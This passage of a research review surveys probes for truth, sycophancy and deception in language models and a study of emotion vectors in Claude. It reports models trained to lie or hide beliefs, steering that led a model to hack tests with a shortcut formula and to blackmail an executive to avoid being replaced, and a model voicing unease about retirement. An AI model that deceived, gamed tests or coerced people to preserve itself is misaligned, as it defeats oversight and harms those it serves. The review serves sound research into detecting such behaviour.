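cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions, and Σ measures how much the activations' entries vary, separately and together, in the test data. Differences between the probes along directions in which the test data hardly vary have little effect on the result. This matters because the activations have 8,192 entries, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100 dimensions.

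The earlier arrows (2, 3) and (2, −1), whose coordinates are honesty and length, have an ordinary cosine of 0.12. Suppose that honesty has a variance of 1 in the test replies and length only 0.01, because all the replies are about equally long. The numerator is then 4 − 0.03 = 3.97 and the denominator is √4.09 × √4.01 ≈ 4.05, so the weighted cosine is 0.98. If length varied as much as honesty, the weighted cosine would be 0.12.

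Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since it divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations. If probe B separates true from false almost perfectly in its own domain, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's there must also do well.

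So a high weighted cosine shows that two probes make the same predictions on certain data, not that they detect the same thing.

### Sycophantic lying before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into a chat assistant, seems to change how sycophantic lying relates to other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the truth types, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 on the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar change in the probe directions, but only when the researchers limited the size of the probes' weights much more strongly.

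Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not test whether it causes sycophancy, and other evidence suggests that the behavior can change without much change in the internal structure. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39 to 3.5 percent, but the overlap between the attention heads important for sycophancy and those important for judging false statements fell only from 79 to 71 percent.

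Pandey's wider results seem to directly challenge the idea that sycophantic lying is separate. In 12 models, the heads that responded most to a user's wrong answer had a median overlap of 67 percent with those that responded most to false statements. Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in the smallest. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent, while the model's accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70 percent.

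But the two studies measured different things. Pandey read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, and compared prompts where the user was wrong with prompts where the user was right. The resulting direction concerns whether the model takes the user's claim to be false. Ying and colleagues read activations from the model's reply and compared cases where the model gave up its own answer with cases where it kept it. A model could detect false claims the same way everywhere and still have a separate mechanism for going along with them.

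Sycophancy may also need to be divided. When Pandey used contested opinions, where neither side is factually wrong, many of the same heads responded, but along directions almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that different heads are involved when a user states an opinion than when the user only asks "Are you sure?". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats flattery separately from agreement, since a model can praise a user extravagantly while giving the right answer.

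### Whether a model in character takes its lines to be true

Role-play is a hard case for lie detectors because a model playing Darwin may assert that light travels through an ether without taking it to be true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical characters. They used a truth probe to score falsehoods the character would have accepted, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Although the models stayed in character almost perfectly, the scores for these falsehoods rose by only 0.05.

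Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. In a misaligned copy of the same model, false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities moved 0.28 toward true on the probe, compared with a shift of 0.12 from a more intensive kind of character training. Yet models with that character training defended their false claims 62 percent of the time when challenged, while the misaligned model did so 56 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the claims differed, but a larger shift on the probe evidently doesn't always come with a greater tendency to defend the claim.

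A long conversation can have a much stronger effect on the probe. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used answers to yes/no questions to find a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. After the user announced that it was opposite day and the model gave a few reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data prevented this reversal. But the direction still reversed on questions about chakras after a conversation in which the model preached about them, while answers about general science kept their usual order. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, scores on that question flipped with each change of speaker. A science fiction story had much less effect.

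These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.05 shift. The studies used different models and conversations of different lengths. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed their statements in the user's turn, but their results changed little when they moved the statements to the model's turn. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, a direction that tracks truth in short exchanges may in long ones track what is true according to the current speaker. They also found cases where steering along a direction had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

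It can be unclear whether a model trained to lie is actually lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. A lie detector would be right not to flag either case. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held beliefs that contradicted what they said.

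So they trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs that each one used its hidden belief. One kind of model learned that the user is a woman and that it must deny knowing this. When it translated the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine "allée". When asked directly, though, it claimed to have no information about the user's gender. On unfamiliar tasks like this translation, models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60 percent of the time in one version of Qwen and 78 percent in another. This is close to the standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs.

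Three detectors that didn't use the model's written reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies.) On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Two of the detectors also did badly when the same concealment was prompted rather than trained, so training can't fully explain their failure. The third, a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", still scored 0.85 on the prompted concealment, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed what the probe relied on.

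### Lies in the same words as honest replies

A lie detector may respond to the wording typical of lies rather than to lying itself. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with identically worded replies. In part of the Liars' Bench benchmark, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows it and honest if it doesn't. Llama-3.3-70B gave exactly this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly.

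Directions that contrast deceptive characters with honest ones scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on these replies. This is not clearly better than chance, since 2.5 percent of random directions scored above 0.733. Random directions probably scored this high because the lies and honest denials answered different questions. One of the character directions had seemed to work on the full set because it flagged nearly every denial of knowledge, whether true or false.

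Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, writing the same denial after each. This knowledge direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies. It also beat the random directions clearly in a Mistral model and barely in a Qwen model, but not in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The direction seems to detect this kind of lie by representing whether the model knows an answer, rather than by representing lying. It would not help detect a model that misled someone with true statements.

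Steering gave nearly the opposite result. When Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama toward deceptive characters, its score for revealing an awkward fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20 across 27 scenarios. They suspect that the direction works through the characters' manner of speaking. If so, the direction changes how forthcoming the model is even though it doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest denial in the same words.

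Such detectors need another check besides identical wording. When a question has only two possible answers, a probe can find what a liar believes by reading the reply and reversing it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.985 this way but fell to chance when trained on honest replies and tested on concealment. A direction that marks the correct option among several passed the same test, so it is better evidence that a model can represent an answer as correct while saying something else.

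### Kinds of deception

Most deception probes learn from a single pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions to cover 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5 percent.

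Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that the probes detect the intent to deceive. The probes are unlikely to be detecting falsehood, because the facts were the same under both instructions and the probes never received the last five tokens. But the experimenters wrote the replies, so the model never chose to deceive anyone. The probes could just as well be detecting that the model has been instructed to deceive.

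On ten data sets of more realistic deception, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each data set raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the scores. But when they chose the best probe using half of a data set, it also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. When they wrote test scenarios for each of 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of them, compared with about three expected by chance.

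However, the 16 probes' scores fell into only three groups, with the counterfeiting probe on its own. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were closely correlated, averaging 0.85. It is hard to think of an ordinary word that covers forgery and white lies but leaves out bluffing, so the model's divisions may not match ours. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also suggests that signals for particular kinds of dishonesty exist but that probes with general training miss them. In a Mistral model, an ordinary probe scored 0.14 on denials of hazardous knowledge, while one trained on some of those denials scored 0.94 on the rest.

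In real use, a model that deceives usually does so without an instruction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to make something up or leave something out, and others only gave it a motive to do so. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 98 percent on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89 percent on spontaneous deception.

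Steering produced a different pattern. The table shows a judge model's 0-to-100 ratings of how deceptive the replies were when Luikham steered toward deception.

| Prompt and type of deception | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motive to deceive, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Motive to deceive, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
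| Told to be honest, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed direction was much better at producing fabrication, but neither direction was consistently better at producing omission. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (53 percent). Other studies found the same split between detection and steering for truthfulness, and here it appears within a single model and kind of behavior.

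### One structure, several or a graded family

A single structure for honesty would not explain all the results. If there were only one, a direction found in one setting should work in most others. This holds fairly well for simple truths, and the overlap between instructed and spontaneous deception also supports a single structure. But in Llama-3.3-70B, a truthful answer can score high on one general probe and low on another if the instructions called for a lie. The knowledge direction also detects some lies that directions for deceptive characters miss.

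The domains are also unlikely to have entirely separate structures, because a probe trained only on definitions scores 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues argue for a spectrum instead, with some directions shared by every domain, some shared by a few, and some specific to one.

To find directions shared across domains, researchers trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. Each of the first five probes was accurate across all the domains. After removing the shared directions, the researchers could still train accurate probes for single domains, but these were close to chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased the information that predicts one type of truth. Probes trained on other types remained perfect in their own domain but transferred to only some of the others. In a model fitted to these results, directions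 shared by three to six domains had the most weight.

This is good evidence of partial sharing, but parts of it could have other explanations. Suppose true statements about geography differ from false ones along (1, 0), and French sentences differ from English ones along (0, 1). Then (1, 1) separates both pairs, although truth and French have nothing in common. So a probe trained on several domains may work on all of them only because it combines unrelated directions. Transfer to a domain the probe wasn't trained on is much stronger evidence. A direction that works in only one domain may reflect how a language model phrased that domain's false statements. A useful control would be to repeat the procedure with unrelated properties and see how general their "shared" direction looked.

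A graded family of directions, some more general than others, seems to best describe how these models represent the truth of simple statements. It describes honesty as a whole less naturally, because a lie can involve knowing an answer, fitting an instruction or giving in to a user. These are different properties, not more or less general versions of truth.

### A general direction that predicts without steering

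Even steering a model along truth directions may not make correct answers much more likely. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, while general directions lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one rose by about 5 percent with the domain-specific directions and fell by about 7 percent with the general ones.

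Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. But a sum of helpful directions should still help a little, and the general directions lowered the score. The drop probably came from sycophancy, because the direction specific to sycophantic lying lowered the score even more.

The test is also a poor measure of honesty. Nobody pressed the model to lie about these questions, so a direction that helped it resist such pressure wouldn't have improved its answers. The experiment shows that the general directions don't help the model recall facts, but they might still affect whether it says what it takes to be true.

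The general direction supports the claim that researchers can decode something related to honesty across many domains. But the direction may track honesty without helping to produce it, so it doesn't yet vindicate using "honesty" to name the structure that makes a model honest.

The sycophancy questions offer a fairer test, because the model's own answers are already on record. Researchers could remove the general direction while an expert urges a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. They could then repeat the test where the model has a different reason to be dishonest, such as to hide an insider trade. If removing the direction made the model less honest in both settings but no worse at plain factual questions, there would be good reason to call it an honesty direction. If only removing the narrower directions had these effects, the general one would be a summary that the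 probe had built from them. It would be useful for monitoring but would play no part in keeping the model honest.

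## Emotion vectors and the difference between representing a state and having it

Steering along general truth directions did little to improve Llama's answers, but steering with emotion vectors can greatly change a model's behavior. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. Steering the model with the desperation vector made it cheat on programming tasks and, in a simulated company, blackmail an executive. Yet the same vector is active when the model reads about a desperate stranger. A model may therefore represent an emotion, and act on that representation, without having the emotion, and the same could be true of honesty and other traits.

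### Stories that never name the emotion

To find the vectors, the researchers had Claude write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They asked for 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of the 171 emotion words, or about 205,000 stories. The topics included an eviction notice and a neighbor who wants to install a fence. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue, thoughts and bodily sensations. In one story for "calm", a man learns that a flood has ruined plans for his surprise party, leans back in his chair and decides that this works out fine.

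The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, and then over all the stories for one emotion. Subtracting the average across emotions gave the vector:

v(calm) = mean(h on "calm" stories) − mean(h across all emotions)

To remove confounds left after the subtraction, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions of variation, enough to account for half of the variance. They then removed the vectors' components along those directions. If neutral text varies mainly in length, this step turns the mixed arrow (2, 3) into (2, 0). It can't remove confounds that hardly vary in neutral text, such as sweaty palms, which are common in the stories about nervousness but wouldn't appear in a neutral dialogue about spreadsheets. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that some confounds remain.

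The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional language. In one test, a user cheerfully reported that a dose of Tylenol had relieved all their pain and asked for help getting more. When the dose was raised from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, although the user sounded just as happy.

The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the structure of emotions found in human psychology. Their first principal component correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports related geometry in Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. But Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the resemblance surprising, because even a simple numerical encoding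 of the emotion words might show the same structure. A system could learn from text how similar emotions are to each other without having any of them.

### What steering changed

The researchers first tested Claude's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which included formatting data into tables and helping someone defraud elderly people. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. They then steered the model while it read the names of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second.

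Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's ordinary activity had predicted preferences. That would be hard to explain if steering worked only by disrupting the model. But disruption may have enlarged the effects, because the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. At that strength, when asked to describe defrauding elderly people, the model steered with the "blissful" vector wrote about brightening someone's day and left out the fraud. With somewhat weaker steering, its response still addressed the fraud but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misreading an option rather than from a change in its preferences.

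The tests of misbehavior used much weaker pushes, at most a tenth of an activation's length. To test for reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a test while defeating its purpose), Claude was given seven programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a long list of numbers faster than any honest method allowed. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula would pass the tests but give wrong answers for other lists.

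In the blackmail test, Claude played Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Alex learned from company emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version used blackmail 22 percent of the time. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the researchers steered against or toward each vector. The reward hacking rates are approximate.

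| Vector | Reward hacking, against (−0.1) | Reward hacking, toward (+0.1) | Blackmail, against (−0.05) | Blackmail, toward (+0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desperate | 5% | 70% | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% | 66% | 0% |

These results largely avoid the circularity of many trait studies because the behavior they measure, hacking a test, is different from sounding desperate. In one example, the model steered toward "desperate" used the shortcut formula while writing in an ordinary, methodical tone. Steering against "calm" led to the same cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

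The vectors also had distinct effects, as Campbell and Fiske would require. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so negative emotion in general doesn't explain the increase. Steering slightly toward "angry" increased blackmail, but when steered strongly, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

Even so, "desperate" may not be the best name. The vector became more active as Claude's attempts to pass a test failed, and it makes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. "Running out of options" would fit these results without referring to an emotion. One could compare the two names using cases where someone has few options left but stays composed, such as a surgeon in an emergency.

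Steering toward "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering against them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Claude normally disagreed politely with a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters, but with the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a profound gift. These vectors changed sycophancy even though they are named for other things, as did the role-playing vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. No vector is simply good or bad. Steering toward "calm", for example, reduced cheating and blackmail but increased sycophancy.

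*Gemotions*, an informal replication in Google's Gemma 4, found much weaker effects. The model blackmailed in 86 percent of runs without steering, 89 percent with "desperate" added, 82 percent with "calm" added and 91 percent with "calm" subtracted. With 100 runs per condition, even the gap between 82 and 91 percent could be due to chance. The high rate without steering left little room for an increase but plenty for "calm" to reduce it. The replication also found the pleasantness axis, but its second axis separated hostile emotions from peaceful ones instead of intense from mild.

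### Whose emotion a vector represents

If the "desperate" vector is active, someone in the text is probably desperate, but not necessarily Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues compared activations at the end of a user's message with those just before Claude's reply, using messages to which Claude would probably react with a different emotion from the user's. The readings at the two points were barely correlated (0.11), and those taken just before the reply predicted its emotion better (0.87) than those from the user's message (0.59). The vectors therefore seem to track the emotion most relevant to the upcoming text. When Claude wrote a monologue for a fictional AI with its own secret goals, the "guilty" vector was active, although the guilt was the character's.

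To test whether the model represents its own emotions in a special way, the researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, varying each speaker's emotion independently. For each speaker's turns, they computed separate vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's.

| | While the human speaks | While the assistant speaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
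| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two "present speaker" vectors for an emotion were very similar, as were the two "other speaker" vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker vectors. Renaming the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result. The model seems to distinguish between whoever is speaking and whoever isn't, and the researchers found no significant sign of vectors reserved for the assistant. The present-speaker vectors resemble the word "I", which refers to whoever uses it.

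The other-speaker vectors also seem to encode part of the response that an emotion calls for. Claude apologized when the researchers steered it with the vector for an angry other speaker, and offered reassurance when they used the vector for a frightened one. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were those for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

To interpret a reading along one of these vectors, we therefore need to know who is speaking and whether they are quoting someone or playing a part. The same may be true of trait directions. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other concepts, and an honesty direction that represented any speaker's honesty wouldn't by itself show that the model was honest.

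### The search for a lasting emotional state

People can stay sad for hours while talking about something else. The researchers looked for a comparable state in Claude using dialogues that began by describing how one speaker felt. That speaker then expressed the emotion, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, told a story with a different emotion or discussed someone else's feelings. The researchers trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had, based on the speaker's turns. On held-out examples, it was right 71 to 83 percent of the time in four of the conditions and 39 percent of the time for neutral topics, compared with about 7 percent for guessing.

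The neutral condition is the most informative. In the other conditions, a language model wrote the dialogue knowing the speaker's real emotion, so the wording could have revealed it. In the neutral condition, the researchers added emotional introductions to dialogues that were already neutral. The 39 percent result therefore suggests that some information from the introduction carried over into unrelated text.

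But the probe didn't generalize convincingly. When the researchers ran it on a large collection of natural documents, it was only weakly active, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

The dialogues about hidden emotions also produced what the researchers called "emotion deflection" vectors. They chose this name because the vectors were most active in natural text when people denied or avoided an emotion, for example by saying "I am not angry", and because steering with the sadness vector made a grieving character say "I'm fine". If they had named the vectors "inner anger" or "inner sadness", after the emotions in the instructions, they would have mistaken covering up an emotion for the emotion itself. The anger vector was active while Claude wrote a politely worded blackmail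 email, but steering with such vectors had little or no effect on how often it blackmailed.

None of this rules out a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or might use attention to look up the relevant emotion in earlier text when needed. *Emotion is not External Knowledge* (Tang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) supports the second possibility. It identifies a small set of attention heads that pick up emotional cues, which can stay relevant after the topic changes. The paper concerns emotions that a model infers from a conversation, not emotions of its own. Still, a similar mechanism could let the Assistant, the character that Claude plays when it answers users, seem sad throughout a conversation without the model maintaining a state of sadness between lookups.

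### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions". They mean that it expresses itself and behaves in ways modeled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that abstract representations of emotion concepts drive this behavior. They don't claim that Claude feels anything, that its mechanisms resemble those of the human brain, or that it represents emotions more strongly than other concepts. The same method could yield vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and nobody would conclude that Claude was hungry.

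In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust illustrates this functional use of words with a laptop's memory. We say that a laptop has memory because it stores information for later use, without supposing that it experiences remembering. So a psychological word can apply literally to a machine in a functional sense. Memory in this sense clearly means storing information, but it is much less clear what emotions do and whether Claude's vectors do it.

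One objection is that Claude has only the concepts of emotions. The vectors come from stories about fictional people, and representing what such people feel helps a model predict what they will do next. A novelist likewise has to think about a character's desperation when writing what the character does next. If the novelist made the character calmer, the plot would change, but the novelist need never have been desperate. On this view, steering changes how the model represents a character's feelings, and blackmail follows because it fits the story.

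Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors are part of how the model represents characters, but they think the vectors shouldn't be dismissed as "just" character simulation. The model writes code and emails while playing the Assistant, so anything that influences that character can affect what the model writes. They conclude that the distinction between representing emotions and having them as humans do may not be important for understanding the model's behavior.

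This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the vectors don't matter, because an AI agent playing a blackmailer, unlike a character in a novel, could send a real email. But the reply doesn't show that Claude or the Assistant is desperate, and the paper doesn't say that it does. It supports the claim that the model's representation of desperation helps produce its behavior, which could be true even if nothing in the model is desperate.

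Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that the distinction matters even to people who care only about safety, because role-play and real functional states lead to different predictions about when a model will behave dangerously. If Claude were playing a desperate character, a prompt that called for a composed professional might remove the danger even though the situation was just as bad. The same prompt might help much less if repeated failure had put the model itself into a desperate state.

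### What having an emotion would add

Williams asks what a model would need to have functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure whether or not they are conscious. Pleasure normally makes an animal want more of something, and displeasure less. People also act to change the state itself, as when they take a painkiller for a headache. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't systematically test for either kind of motivation. They steered with particular emotions but never along the pleasantness axis, and steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

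Moods also affect judgment. Researchers can train an animal to approach one signal for a reward and avoid another that leads to punishment, then show it a signal in between. Animals in a bad state avoid this ambiguous signal more often. Researchers could similarly test whether a model steered toward "gloomy" interprets ambiguous evidence more pessimistically. But a model playing a gloomy character might do the same, so this test wouldn't rule out role-play.

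Williams also points out that people experience their emotions as their own, whereas Claude uses the same vectors for every speaker, which suggests to Williams that the vectors may be closer to beliefs about what someone feels. This isn't decisive, because the human brain probably also uses some of the same machinery for its own emotions and other people's, and whatever makes an emotion one's own might lie elsewhere. Some philosophers hold that the mental states belong to the character and not to the model that produces it. If so, characters could share vectors and still each have their own emotions. Williams leans toward the view that the model is role-playing, partly because a fairly localized representation seems to control which character it plays, which looks more like an actor keeping a part in mind than like a human personality.

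Han and colleagues (2026), in a study Williams reviews, found something closer to a state of the model's own. They trained a small Qwen model to move through a maze described in text, where some squares earned a reward and others a penalty. The difference in activations between the two outcomes also tracked whether the model had succeeded at unrelated tasks, such as math problems. Steering toward the penalty end made the model more self-doubting and less confident in its answers. The steering also worked in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training apparently used an existing axis. Williams replies that a chess player can know she is losing without feeling bad about it. It is also unclear whether the axis would respond the same way to someone else's failure.

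Goldenberg and Gross (2026), two psychologists who study emotion, set a different standard in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* They argue that an emotion involves both interpreting a situation and reorganizing how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Claude does interpret situations, but they think its emotion vectors affect its output only as any other feature of the context would. They conclude that the vectors probably represent the meanings of emotion words.

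One of their arguments seems weak. They note that brain activity during an emotion such as fear varies widely between people and occasions, whereas Claude has one consistent vector for it. But that vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging always gives a single vector, however much the activations vary from story to story. So having a "fear" vector doesn't show that Claude represents fear the same way each time.

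Their point about reorganization is stronger, though Sofroniew and colleagues largely didn't test it. For example, they didn't measure whether steering toward "afraid" makes attention heads concentrate on threatening parts of the text. Researchers could check this directly with an open model. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept such evidence if the changes were sustained and affected several systems at once. They don't require a body or conscious feelings, and they compare the case to collective fear, in which a group attends to a threat and makes decisions faster.

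### Zare's case for emotion without character

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use to Claude's emotion vectors. The evidence is strongest for use, because changing the vectors changes the model's behavior. But Zare calls this a weak form of use, since it shows that the vectors have effects, not that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion would.

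Zare finds partial support for coherence, because similar emotions have similar vectors. Researchers haven't systematically tested whether rewording a text leaves the readings unchanged, and it isn't obvious what else coherence would require of emotions. A result Zare doesn't discuss also supports coherence. When a user wrote about not feeling an emotion, its vector was active in early layers but almost inactive in later ones, so the model had processed the "not" by then.

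On uniformity, Zare argues that using the same vectors for different speakers doesn't show that they work across different topics. This may be too strict, since the vectors changed how Claude wrote code even though the stories were mostly about everyday events in people's lives. But Herrmann and Levinstein's standard concerns reading a representation, and vectors that steer a model well don't necessarily allow accurate reading.

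Fear can't be true or false, so it has no direct equivalent of accuracy. The closest thing is whether it is appropriate to the situation. In the Tylenol example, more fear at a higher dose seems appropriate, but that is a judgment about how one ought to respond, which can't be derived from measurements of activations.

Zare draws on Aristotle's account of appropriate emotion and character, in which a courageous person reliably feels neither too much nor too little fear for the situation. Zare proposes three conditions for a machine to have character in this sense. Some of its internal variables must matter to its continued operation, as hunger does for an animal. Its experiences must form a history that changes how it responds later. It must also have a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

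Zare argues that current language models don't meet these conditions. A model can look up a record of an earlier conversation, but this is different from having changed because of it. Zare illustrates the first condition by contrasting a depleted battery with a sentence describing one, which a system can ignore or contradict. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a programming session in which the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The increase could be a reaction to a real limit or only to words about one. As a test, Zare proposes comparing an agent whose budget runs out with one that only reads that its budget has run out.

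The conclusion about character depends on these conditions, and Zare concedes that their necessity is "argued rather than demonstrated". A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel could reject them, because on that view staying calm in every kind of difficulty is enough for a calm character.

### Passing states and lasting traits

Zare uses Aristotle's words for the difference between a passing state and a lasting trait. A *pathos* (plural *pathē*) is an episode of emotion, such as being afraid now. A *hexis* is a stable disposition, such as cowardice. Cowards aren't always afraid, and brave people sometimes are. In Zare's notation,

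x(t+1) = F(x(t), c(t))

Here x is the system's internal state, c is the context, including any memories, and F is the rule that determines the next state. Each step is a turn in a conversation or an action, not a single token. Measuring activity along an emotion vector gives information about x. A trait is a property of F, because it concerns which states the system enters in which contexts.

Suppose two models give these readings along a "desperate" vector as they fail more and more tests. The numbers are invented.

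| Failed tests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Easily discouraged model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two models are in the same state before the first failure, but they respond differently to setbacks. "Easily discouraged" describes the second row as a whole, not any single reading in it. If steering adds 0.5 to the steady model's readings, they become 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. After three failures, the steered model is as desperate as the easily discouraged one, but it was already desperate before anything went wrong.

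Steering studies of traits usually add the same vector throughout a reply, so they may be inducing a state instead of giving the model a trait. A high reading on an honesty direction might also mean only that the model is being honest at the moment. Its general honesty might depend on how its weights connect situations to that direction, which a search for a single honesty direction wouldn't find.

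The closest thing to a trait in Anthropic's study is an effect of post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion vectors in Claude and its base version just before each replied to a range of prompts. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active, while "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less active. The changes were similar for neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic retiring it, the base version answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the post-trained version described "something unsettling about obsolescence".

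This looks something like a temperament, because training consistently changed how the model responds to many situations. It fits the idea that a trait lies in the connections between situations and emotion vectors, since the researchers used the same vectors for both versions of the model. But they measured a single moment before each reply, so the result doesn't show that the pattern lasts through a long conversation. The pattern may also belong to the Assistant character and not to the model as a whole. Researchers could test this by checking whether the pattern persists when the model drifts out of that character, which they can track along a direction called the Assistant Axis.

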